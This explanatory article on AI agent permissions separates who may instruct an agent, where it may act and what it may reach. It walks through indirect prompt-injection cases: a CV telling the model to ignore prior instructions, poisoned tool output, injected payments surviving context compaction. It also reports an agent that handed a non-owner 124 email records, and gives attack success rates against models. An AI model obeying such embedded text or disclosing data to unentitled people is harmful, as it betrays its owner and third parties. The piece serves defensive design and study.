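# Who may instruct an AI agent, where it may act and what it may touch: separating three kinds of permission

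## What are the three questions behind an agent's permissions?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read data and carry out actions. A plain chatbot only produces text, whereas an agent's text can run a command, send an email or rewrite a file. People give an agent access to mailboxes, code and calendars so that it can do useful work, and someone has to decide how much of that access it may use and on whose instructions. One way is to set three limits separately: who may instruct the agent, through which channels it may act, and which data and systems it may reach. This idea appears in product documentation, and parts of it appear in recent research, but it is not an established standard, and whether the three limits are separate is an open question.

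### How text becomes action

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles a prompt, a list of items that each have a role. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The list contains standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, some facts about the machine and finally the user's message. A server converts the list into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates more tokens in reply.

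The model's reply is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request, with a tool name and arguments, for the surrounding software (the harness) to carry out. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model calls a tool named `shell`, giving as arguments the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the folder to run it in. The harness, not the model, executes the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and queries the model again with the longer prompt. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model replies with a message.

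So an action the model proposes doesn't take effect until the software runs it. *PROVISO* (2026), which presents a method for choosing an agent's actions according to where its inputs came from, calls the moment between these two steps the commitment point. Ordinary code can refuse calls at that point by fixed rules. This deterministic check applies the same rules even if someone has thoroughly misled the model.

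Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested a setup of this kind, in which a tool required a valid signed approval before making a protected change such as a payment. When given invalid approvals, Nemotron still requested the change in 52.1% of trials and Llama in 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests because its code rejects every invalid approval, so the request rates are more informative. A false claim could still pass the check if it had a valid signature from a compromised signer.

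### Why injected text works

In Bolin's example, the contents of the README file go into the same prompt as the user's request, so the model reads the README author's words alongside the user's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, warns that retrieved documents and tool responses may shape an agent's behaviour as directly as the user's instructions do.

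Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its user or operator did not authorise. It is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The line can work even though the candidate has no direct access to the system.

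The title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack by passing the visitor's text as a parameter, which the database engine never interprets as a command. The same fix is not possible inside a language model, because the model does not separate kinds of input and only predicts the next token from a sequence of tokens. Role labels and warning markers can make an attack less likely to succeed, but they are also input, which the model may weigh well or badly. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way that database injection largely has.

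Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, likewise call it a structural feature of these systems and not a fixable bug. In their tests, one agent refused fake administrator tags in more than 14 variations, along with instructions that a researcher had hidden in an encoded string and in an image. Other agents in the study complied with much more ordinary requests, so a permission system should not depend on models resisting.

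Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when one party gets it to misuse authority that another party gave it. The name comes from Norm Hardy's story about a compiler. David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". If an attacker can steer the model, the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, so the sensible response is to limit what those tools can do.

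### Who, where and what

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. Its security documentation states the three limits plainly, telling operators to be deliberate about who can talk to the bot, where it may act and what it can touch, and to start with the smallest access that works. It also says that no setup is perfectly secure. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, which connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and similar channels. When a message comes in, the gateway assembles the chat history, the permitted tools and other context, then calls the model.

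Each of these questions needs a more exact form before anyone can build on it.

*Input provenance* is the record of which principals wrote or influenced the text that led to an action. A principal is a person, organisation or program on whose authority something is asked or done. Input provenance covers more than "who can talk to the bot". OpenClaw's sender rules decide whose messages start the agent, but even if only the owner can message it, the agent still reads web pages, emails and attachments by other people, as the documentation points out. If an agent reads a stranger's web page and writes itself a summary, the stranger has influenced that summary. *PROVISO* therefore treats whatever an agent produces after reading external content, including its own reasoning, as external in origin.

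*Action venue* is the tool, channel or destination through which an action takes effect. The same reply has very different consequences on a public web page than in a private chat.

*Resource scope* is the set of data and systems an agent may read or change.

OpenClaw's page doesn't clearly separate the second and third of its questions. Further down, its advice on where the bot may act covers group allowlists, tools, sandboxing and device permissions together. But a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, largely determines which files an agent can reach, and that is a matter of resource scope by the definitions above.

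### What the ordinary access record leaves out

Long before AI agents, computer security had its own three-part way to record a permission: a subject performs an action on an object. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) gave abstract models of such mechanisms. The best known is the access matrix, a table with a row for each party that acts, a column for each object and the permitted actions in the cells. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), which defines a standard way for one program to request an access decision from another, still uses subjects, actions and resources. An earlier draft (OpenID Foundation, 2025) added an optional fourth field for context, such as the time of day. For agents, *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes a principal's authority by the operations it may perform, the resources they apply to and any approvals involved.

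Resource scope fits the object field well. Venue fits less well because it is split between the action (which tool) and the object (which destination). Provenance has no obvious field, because the subject field identifies who makes the request, not who wrote the sentence that caused it. For an agent, the requester is always the agent, perhaps with a note that it works for its owner.

The omission does little harm in conventional software, because a programmer fixed the sequence of calls in advance and text that passes through the program normally doesn't affect which call comes next. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, identify this as the difference between agents and older systems, because an agent's control flow is formed at run time from a context that mixes instructions with outside observations. The format's optional context field could record who wrote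 the text behind a call, but it is hard to know which names to write.

The gap widens when one running agent serves several people. OpenClaw's documentation warns that if several people can message an agent with tools, each of them can direct it to use the same permissions. In a shared Slack workspace, any sender on the allowed list can get the agent to run commands or open files that its policy allows, and if the agent holds sensitive credentials, any of those senders may be able to extract them. Separate chat sessions keep people's conversations apart but do not give each person separate rights on the machine.

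Models could in principle do the sorting themselves, and they have become fairly good at it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the usual chat format has a single user role, so software that serves several people has to put all their messages into that role with name labels. They tested 26 models on such input. In one scenario, the model guarded confidential records while simulated colleagues, some falsely claiming authority, asked to see them. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for serving people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for serving those people, which is impressive for a model that has only name labels to rely on, but less reliable than people expect a file server to be.

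Shapira and colleagues observed this failure outside a benchmark. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break live OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted use of a command line. One researcher, who did not own the agent, said the request was urgent and asked for a table of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records, mostly unrelated to that researcher, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails. The study was designed to show that such failures happen and does not report how often. In an access record, every one of those reads would look legitimate, because the subject was the agent, the action was reading, and the object was the agent's own mailbox, which it was allowed to read.

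An agent sometimes needs to use information from people other than its owner. An assistant that fixes a fault a stranger has reported, for example, must use the stranger's description of the fault. Zhou and Zhang note that information can influence a decision without granting authority. In their example, a trusted directory may supply the correct address for a report, but that does not entitle the directory to approve sending anything more. A limit on provenance therefore has to let the agent use the stranger's information without letting that information expand what the agent may do.

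### Other people draw the lines elsewhere

Several recent designs also divide an agent's permissions into parts, but in different ways. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* allows an action only if the network lets the agent reach the destination, the service accepts its credentials, and the agent may take that category of action there. None of these three layers covers authorship, though untrusted data does trigger a human review. OpenAI's guide divides an agent's reachable surface into data and systems, actions, and destinations, which splits venue in two. Zhu and colleagues separate communication, authorisation and execution, so an agent may pass on a message about a payment without being allowed to approve or make the payment. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that checks actions as they happen, tests only whether the action is authorised and whether the material it carries may cross a protected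 boundary.

Sources disagree most about tools. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, groups tools with resources as things that access control limits. It treats provenance separately, as a help in deciding whether a particular action should proceed. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control framework for agents, argues for permissions over resources instead of tool calls. Under this approach, a rule would name the calendar entries an agent may change, whichever tool it uses. This makes sense because two tools can often reach the same data, but the choice of tool can also change what an agent can reach. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

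A Slack channel is even harder to classify. It is a source because people in it write messages that direct the agent, a venue because the agent posts there, and a resource because the agent can search its history. Most of the confusion goes away if each thing is labeled by its role in a particular action rather than by what kind of thing it is. When the agent posts, the channel is the venue, and the data that went into the post falls under resource scope. When the agent reads the history, the channel is the resource, and the people who wrote the messages become part of the provenance of whatever the agent does next. By the same rule, a tool is a venue, and the files or records it opens are resources. Some overlap remains, since posting to a channel also changes the channel.

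### An assistant with three correspondents

Suppose a software developer runs an assistant that receives messages from its owner, a teammate and a stranger. It can act in a private chat with the owner, in a team channel, and in a public issue thread (a web page where anyone may report or comment on a fault in a project). It has access to a private repository (a store of code and its history), a public repository and the owner's calendar.

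The teammate asks in the team channel for a meeting on Thursday. The assistant checks the calendar and proposes a time in the same channel. The reply's provenance is the teammate, its venue is the team channel and its resource is the calendar. Most owners would be content with this, as long as the reply offers a free hour without mentioning the medical appointment next to it.

Later the stranger reports a fault in the public issue thread and, in the same post, asks for the matching settings file from the private repository. The owner, who has not read the report, types "deal with the open issues" in the private chat. The assistant reads the thread, opens the private repository and posts the file as a comment. An access log would show that the assistant, on its owner's instruction, read a repository the owner had opened to it and commented in a thread where it often comments, but the stranger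 would not appear in the log.

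## Can one permission policy be split into three separate lists?

None of the three limits alone would have blocked the settings file. The owner lets strangers report faults and lets the assistant comment in the issue thread and read the private repository, and would object only to the combination. Three separate lists can represent a policy only if combinations don't matter, and for a small policy it is easy to count how much they matter.

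A permission here is a triple of principal, venue and resource. The triple (teammate, team channel, private repository) lets the assistant use the private repository when acting in the team channel at the teammate's request. A policy is the set of triples the owner allows, and the software refuses everything else. Adding the venue as a third dimension turns Lampson's access matrix into a cube. A triple leaves out the purpose of an action, which would need a fourth entry.

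### Nine permissions become twenty-seven

Suppose the owner in the running example wants this policy:

| | Private chat | Team channel | Public issue thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | both repositories, calendar | both repositories | public repository |
| Teammate | nothing | both repositories | nothing |
| Stranger | nothing | nothing | public repository |

The owner has six triples, the teammate two and the stranger one, nine in all. This owner allows calendar access only in the private chat, so the assistant could not answer the teammate's request for a Thursday meeting. An owner who wanted it to answer such requests could add a fourth resource containing only free and busy hours, but three are enough for this count.

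Suppose the assistant's settings page has three boxes: people who may direct it, channels it may act in, and resources it may use. An action passes if its person, channel and resource each appear in the right box. The actions that pass therefore form a product, meaning every combination of a listed person, channel and resource. All three people, channels and resources occur somewhere in the nine triples, so the boxes must list them all. That allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 triples, which is 18 too many, including the one where the stranger gets the private repository in the public thread.

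The owner could instead shorten the lists until they allow nothing unwanted. The largest product that fits inside the policy has four triples. It could, for example, allow the owner and the teammate to use both repositories in the team channel, or the owner alone to use both repositories in the private chat and the team channel. Either choice excludes more than half of the triples the owner wanted, and neither lets the assistant do anything with a stranger's fault report.

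The excess grows quickly with the number of people. If ten colleagues share an assistant, and each may use only their own file in their own private chat, the intended policy allows 10 combinations of person, chat and file, but the three lists allow 1,000. This is the shared authority that OpenClaw warns about.

People use lists anyway because they are short. Kent (1983), in *A Simple Guide to Five Normal Forms in Relational Database Theory*, describes the same trade-off for databases, where listing every combination multiplies the number of entries and separate tables only add them. His test for when separation is safe also works for permissions. If an employee can use every skill in every language, storing skills and languages in two separate tables loses no information. If the employee can type in three languages but cook only French cuisine, the pairings have to be recorded. By this test,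 the three limits are independent only if everyone who may direct the agent may do so in every venue with every resource, which few owners with more than one correspondent would want.

### Tables of pairs do better, but not always

A less drastic split uses three tables of pairs: who may direct the assistant where, which resources it may use where, and who may use which resources. An action is allowed if all three of its pairs are in the tables. In the running example, the tables have five, six and six entries, and together they allow exactly the nine intended triples.

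The example is easy, though, because everyone who may direct the assistant in a given venue may use the same resources there, so the who-where and where-what tables alone would be enough.

Kent gives a case that is harder to split. A sales agent named Smith sells Ford cars and GM trucks, but not Ford trucks or GM cars. If both companies make both kinds of vehicle, separate tables of who represents whom, who makes what and who sells what would wrongly imply that Smith sells Ford trucks. The three tables are enough only if everyone who sells a product sells it for every company they represent that makes it. The corresponding rule for an AI agent is that a person may use a resource in a venue if they may direct the agent there, they may use the resource somewhere, and the resource may appear in that venue for somebody.

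A policy can easily break this rule. Suppose Ana may use file 1 through tool X and file 2 through tool Y, while Ben may use file 2 through X and file 1 through Y. The policy allows only these four triples of person, tool and file. But Ana and Ben each use both tools and both files, and each tool handles both files, so the tables contain every possible pair and therefore allow all eight triples.

A single exception has the same effect. If Ana and Ben may do everything except that Ben may not use file 1 through X, each pair in the forbidden triple still occurs in some permitted triple, so the tables of pairs cannot record the exception.

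### Why Clark and Wilson required triples

Accounts departments depend on policies like the Ana and Ben policy. For example, tool X might enter invoices and tool Y approve them, with the files holding the invoices of two branches. Ana enters one branch's invoices and approves the other's, and Ben does the reverse. The pair tables would let Ana enter and approve the same invoice, which is the fraud the arrangement exists to prevent.

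David Clark and David Wilson built a security model around this concern in 1987. Military security at the time was mostly about keeping secrets, but businesses worry at least as much about someone falsifying the books. In their model, users can change protected data only by running certified programs, which take the data from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list whose entries each name a user, a program and the data that program may touch for that user. Certifying the programs is not enough, because one person could use two certified programs to order goods that never arrive and then pay for them. The entries therefore have to divide the steps among different people.

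*Commercial Security*, a text from the University of Cambridge, describes the result as "a three dimensional access control model: people, functions, and data". It adds that the system needs a two-stage check, starting with whether the person may run the function. The second stage must still take the person into account, because if it checked only whether the approval program may touch the file, Ana could again approve her own invoice.

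The Clark-Wilson model doesn't fully fit AI agents. Nobody can certify a language model the way Clark-Wilson requires for programs, though the tools it calls could qualify. Clark-Wilson entries, like those in the access matrix, also don't record who wrote the text that led to an action.

### How products write combinations down

Several current products let an operator combine different kinds of permission in one rule. OpenClaw's *Groups* documentation describes a setting, `toolsBySender`, that changes which tools one sender can use in one group chat. In its Telegram example, group members can't have the agent run commands or read or write files, except for one sender, who can have it run commands. The more specific group setting takes precedence, but a ban in the agent's general policy overrides it. The rule combines sender, group and tool, but it doesn't name a resource, and it checks only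 the sender who triggered the agent.

Redpanda, a data company with a platform for running agents, uses the policy language Cedar, in which each rule permits or forbids an action by a principal on a resource. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* includes a rule that stops contractors from calling the tool `execute_query` on the `zendesk` server. Cedar identifies a tool by its name alone, so if the administrator leaves out the server clause, the rule blocks tools of that name on every server the contractors can reach. A rule that forbids always overrides one that permits, which makes exceptions easy to add.

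OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system, stores relations between pairs of things and represents a combination as a single named object. For example, sending a message to a particular Slack channel becomes one object that joins the tool and the channel. Each job an agent takes on becomes a "task" with its own permissions, and the application checks both that the user may reach the resource and that the task may perform the action. Tables of pairs can hold any set of triples if each triple gets its own name, but the application has to create these records when a task starts and delete them when it ends.

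A cruder approach is to run several agents, each with its own three lists. For the running example, three agents reproduce the policy exactly:

- a private agent for the owner, with all three resources (three triples)
- a team agent for the owner and the teammate, with both repositories (four triples)
- a public agent for the owner and the stranger, with the public repository (two triples)

This is close to OpenClaw's advice to split agents and credentials wherever trust changes. OpenClaw also offers a lighter version, in which one agent has full tools in direct messages and a sandbox with fewer tools in groups. The two modes share a workspace and memory, so OpenClaw recommends a second agent if personal and public material must never mix. Splitting works well when trust depends on the venue, as it does here, but badly for Ana and Ben, whose four triples would need four agents.

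### When several people influence one action

An action can also have two people behind it. Suppose the owner writes "fix what the latest report describes" in the team channel, and that report, written by the stranger, asks for a weaker security setting in the private repository. The owner may use that repository in the team channel but the stranger may not, so a check on the owner alone would allow the change.

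The cautious rule allows an action only if everyone whose words influenced it has permission for it. If X is the set of those people, the assistant may use resource r in venue v only if the policy contains (p, v, r) for every p in X. When the owner and the teammate both influence an action, the assistant may use only the two repositories in the team channel, which are two of the owner's six permissions. When the owner and the stranger do, it may use only the public repository in the public thread. The teammate and the stranger have no permissions in common.

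*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies this rule to agents. In its example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Although Ben supplied only the status and didn't choose the tool or the record, the agent may make the update only if both Ava and Ben have permission to make it. The check is deterministic, uses the organisation's existing permissions and doesn't need to judge whether any text is malicious. Adding a person to the list of influences can remove permissions but never add them. The paper also shows that no other safe rule based only on the list of influences and the current permissions could allow more.

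They prove that the rule prevents any action that an influencing principal was not entitled to take, under five assumptions:

- every action goes through the check
- the record names everyone who influenced the action
- the software applies the rule correctly
- it checks again just before acting, and performs exactly the action it checked
- the list of influences is known and not empty (an empty list would trivially satisfy a rule about everyone on it)

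The record of influences is the hardest of these to get right. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system records only Ava as its author, the check will miss the attacker's influence. An attacker who controls a message gateway could also forward one trusted person's message and withhold another's that contradicts it. The record would then name the delivered message's author but not the attacker who chose which message to deliver.

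*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) proposed this rule for programs that mix trusted and untrusted code. Systems such as Java already limited a piece of code to the rights shared by everything on the call stack, the list of functions still waiting to finish. But a function leaves the stack when it returns, even though its result may affect what happens next. In the paper's example, a trusted library calls an unknown function and then deletes a file, and the unknown function may have changed which file. The paper therefore limited code to the rights shared by all code that had run, including functions that had returned. A web page that an agent read an hour ago is much like the returned function, because its text may still be in the prompt.

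### What the cautious rule costs

The rule blocks good requests along with bad ones. If the stranger reports a real fault that needs fixing in the private repository, the assistant can't fix it, because the stranger has no rights there. Applied literally to the policy above, the rule would even stop the assistant from discussing the report with its owner in the private chat. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt avoid that result by using separate checks on visibility and consent for messages, but their proof does not cover those checks.

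The order of work also matters. Suppose one action needs Ava's document and another needs Ben's, and neither person may perform the other's action. An agent that reads both documents first can perform neither action. It can perform both if it reads Ava's document and performs her action before reading Ben's document and performing his, provided Ben's action doesn't depend on what Ava wrote. If one action needs both documents, changing the order doesn't help. It is unknown how often this would interfere with ordinary work, because the benchmark runs in *Conflux* only read data.

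Abadi and Fournet let a piece of code deliberately restore lost rights, but only up to the limit of its own rights. An agent needs something similar if it is to act on strangers' reports at all. A person or a fixed program has to restore the rights, and the language model can't, because the stranger's text may be steering it.

An agent limited to the rights shared by everyone who influenced an action can still reveal information to readers who aren't allowed to see it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer may see salaries, but some people in the channel may not, and the agent could post the salaries because it acts with the officer's permission. To prevent this, the agent would have to post only what everyone in the channel may see, and it has no standard way to work that out.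 Under the same rule, the policy in the running example lets the private repository appear in the team channel because everyone there may see it.

### Separate settings and separate checks

An operator can configure the three limits separately, by editing one list and leaving the others alone, but enforcing them separately is much harder. Suppose three programs each receive one fact about an action (its principal, its venue or its resource) and the action goes ahead if all three approve. The permitted actions will always form a product, meaning every combination of an approved principal, venue and resource. In the running example, this either admits 18 unwanted triples or excludes at least five wanted ones. To permit exactly the nine wanted triples, at least one check has to use more than one fact.

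In practice, the facts needed to check permissions are often in different systems. The message gateway has the sender of a request, the file server records which file the agent opened, and the issue tracker stores where a comment will appear. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission at one such boundary does not establish permission at the next, so an agent allowed to read a document may still not be allowed to send it to anyone.

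Redpanda documents a case where an administrator can restrict users to certain network addresses but the system can't enforce the rule as intended. When an agent acts for a user, its request carries the address of Redpanda's environment, not the user's. A rule that lists only office addresses therefore blocks all such requests, and adding the environment's addresses lets them through wherever the user is. OpenClaw's sender list has a similar gap. By default, it doesn't remove quoted messages or chat history from people who aren't on the list, though a separate setting can.

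A limit may also cover one tool but leave open another route to the same outcome. *AuthorityLens* compared two modes of OpenCode, a coding agent, on 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file or reading credentials. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the main agent's file-editing tool but leaves the command line available, and the agent could reach the same 537 outcomes in both modes. Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, but it removes the command line, and the agent could reach only 76 outcomes.

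A check that considers all three facts also needs them to be available when it runs. The assistant reads the settings file in one tool call and posts the comment in a later one. Where the file's contents will end up may not be determined yet when the assistant reads it. The issue tracker later receives only text, with no indication that it came from a private repository or that a stranger asked for it. The harness has to carry that information from the read to the post, which is what label tracking does.

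## How can an agent tell whose words are instructions?

Software has to identify the right requester before it can pass that requester's name from one tool call to the next. "Who may instruct the agent" can mean whose message may start the agent, whose text it may read while running, or whose text may shape what it does. In the case of the settings file, the owner started the assistant, but the assistant also read the stranger's report, and the stranger's request determined what it did. A list of names can control who starts an agent, but it does much less to control the text the agent reads, and most products leave the model to determine which text should shape an action.

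### Who may start the agent

OpenClaw checks senders before the model processes their messages. By default, an unknown sender of a direct message gets a short pairing code, and the bot ignores the message until the owner approves that code. Codes expire after an hour, and each channel can have only three pending requests by default. The owner can instead set a fixed allowlist, which blocks everyone else without offering a code, or turn direct messages off. The owner can also open direct messages to anyone, but OpenClaw describes that as a last resort.

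In group chats, OpenClaw first applies its allowlists, which can cover both the group and the senders within it. It then applies any mention rule, which keeps the agent inactive until someone addresses it. Replying to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention but does not get an unlisted person past the sender list. A mention rule makes the agent run less often in a busy group, but it doesn't verify who sent a message.

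Because these checks are ordinary code, a persuasive message can't get past them, but they depend on the messaging app identifying people correctly. OpenClaw treats matching senders by name on Discord, Slack and Microsoft Teams as a dangerous setting, presumably because people can change their display names. OpenClaw puts these checks ahead of any defence inside the model because most failures it sees are simple cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

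### Why everyone on the list has the same rights

The sender list usually controls only whose messages reach the agent, so everyone on it shares the agent's permissions. When the model tries to run a command, the harness checks whether the agent may run commands, not whether the sender may. Unless an operator has written per-sender tool settings, a teammate whom the owner approved for arranging meetings can also ask for anything else the agent can do.

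Separate sessions don't change this. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one session, so the assistant remembers a conversation when its owner switches devices. An operator can give each person a separate session instead, but the session key only routes a message to the right conversation.

The OpenClaw project considers shared rights acceptable for a company team if its members all trust each other and the agent runs on a dedicated machine with no personal accounts. The project usually closes bug reports that treat the lack of per-person rights as a vulnerability, because it never promised such rights.

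### Whose text the agent may see

OpenClaw calls the sender rules *trigger authorization*. It treats *context visibility* separately, which covers the additional text that arrives with a message, such as quoted replies, earlier posts in a thread and forwarded material. Suppose the teammate quotes a stranger's message in the team channel and asks the assistant about it. The assistant starts because the teammate is on the list, and by default it also sees the stranger's words. A stricter setting removes text by people who are not on the list, so the assistant could not see what the teammate is asking about. A third setting removes such text but keeps one explicitly quoted reply.

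These settings filter only chat messages, not what the agent opens while working, so prompt injection can happen even if strangers can't message the bot, as OpenClaw admits. Some tools for GitHub also filter issue text by author. OpenClaw suggests having a second agent without tools read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. The second agent can't do much harm itself, but its summary may repeat a stranger's request.

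### Whose text may shape an action

In an example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. To do this, the agent has to use a file identifier from a search result, but the same result might also contain a request to send a copy to an outside address. A list of trusted authors can't separate the identifier from the request, because both come from the same source. Both would also influence a tool call, but the identifier only fills in a detail of what the user asked for, while the request adds a recipient the user never mentioned.

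The paper's proposed defence, SARA, places a check between the agent and its tools. One part looks for text that suggests an action, without judging whether the text is malicious, and records its source. When the agent later attempts an action with outside effects, another part looks for support for that action in the user's request and in the results of earlier authorised calls. An address from a suspicious passage doesn't become acceptable through repetition in the history. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in the four main test settings. SARA still has to interpret what the user meant and can get it wrong. Stricter designs track the origin of each value and interpret less.

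### Teaching the model to rank its sources

The more common approach is to train the model to make the distinction itself. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then text from tools and web pages. They trained GPT-3.5 on generated examples in which lower-ranked text either fitted or conflicted with higher-ranked instructions, and taught it to ignore the conflicting text. For web pages and tool results, they simply taught it to ignore any instruction it found. The trained model resisted attacks better, including kinds absent from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

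OpenAI's later *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, keeps a ranking of this kind and gives tool output no authority by default. Researchers have tried other ways to separate instructions from data. According to *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, StruQ puts the two in separate structured channels, SecAlign trains models to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions, and spotlighting marks the origin of untrusted text.

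OpenClaw puts boundary markers and a source label around external content. It also deletes strings that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new role, since an attacker could otherwise use them to make part of a web page look like a system message. These measures help, but the markers work only if the model follows them. OpenClaw describes instructions in the system prompt as "soft guidance only" and relies on tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and allowlists for enforcement.

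### When the role label names the wrong author

Roles help only if the harness assigns them correctly, and in long sessions it often doesn't. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the summary went back into the conversation as a user message, so anything the summary repeated from a web page or a bank record looked like the user's own words.

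This matters even for agents that don't rely on the model to resist injection. Progent, for example, reads the user's request, writes a list of permitted tool calls and refuses everything else. Fei and colleagues had it write a new list for each request, because an agent limited to its first list finished only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% without that limit. In their example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and one transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent refuses the payment. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, so Progent writes a new list that permits one transfer, to the attacker's account.

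Better summaries solve only part of the problem. The strongest models usually flagged injected instructions when summarizing, but they rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user had already said whom to pay, and an attacker's notice stated a different account number as fact. When the user then asked to pay the rent, the policy written from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, while the policy written from the user's own words never allowed it.

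Fei and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what any check can do if it sees only text and not who wrote it. Let p be the probability that the check accepts an account number from a genuine record, and q the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

p − q ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance between genuine and forged text. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. The reason is simple: given identical text, the check must behave identically, whoever wrote it. If d is 0.2 and the check accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 75% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the genuine format perfectly, d is zero and the check accepts both equally often.

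Their remedy is to give the agent and the permission check different inputs. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and copies the message unchanged through every compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the check reads only tagged messages, and it permits nothing if one is missing, altered or out of order. No attack succeeded in 40 test episodes. An attacker can still make the check block legitimate work. And if the user says "pay the amount on the invoice to the account it gives", the tag shows only that the user wrote that sentence, so the invoice's author must be verified separately.

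### How well current models resist

Most systems still depend partly on the model, and the best models have improved a great deal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The security company Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and now also runs a public bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use.

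Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models. Anthropic published results from it in the 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1. Attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% with 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

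Even a 0.1% success rate is not negligible when an attack is easy to repeat. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the benchmark rate held, about one of the thousand agents reading it would follow the hidden instruction.

Repeating an attack can also make it more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%. In a coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. A model's resistance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the setting and the number of attempts.

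The Fable 5.1 card also reports tests in which the attacker was an AI system or a professional tester. The added safeguards are probes that check tool results for injected instructions. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

| Setting for Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with them | Scenarios breached, without and with |
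|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier AI attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger AI attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

The high coding figures cover two models. When a safety filter for cybersecurity topics blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened for about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, although the two models may not have received equally difficult requests. People using the product are still exposed to the weaknesses of both models, since either may answer a request.

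### What happens when attackers adapt

The two coding rows differ only in the attacker. The change was even larger for Claude Opus 5, whose rate without added safeguards rose from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. The first figure alone would have made the model look nearly safe. Anthropic considers the second test much harsher than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test, and real attackers rarely know their target so well. That is a good reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but the first attacker had also trained on those scenarios, so the low figure partly reflected a weaker attacker.

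*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using attackers that adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

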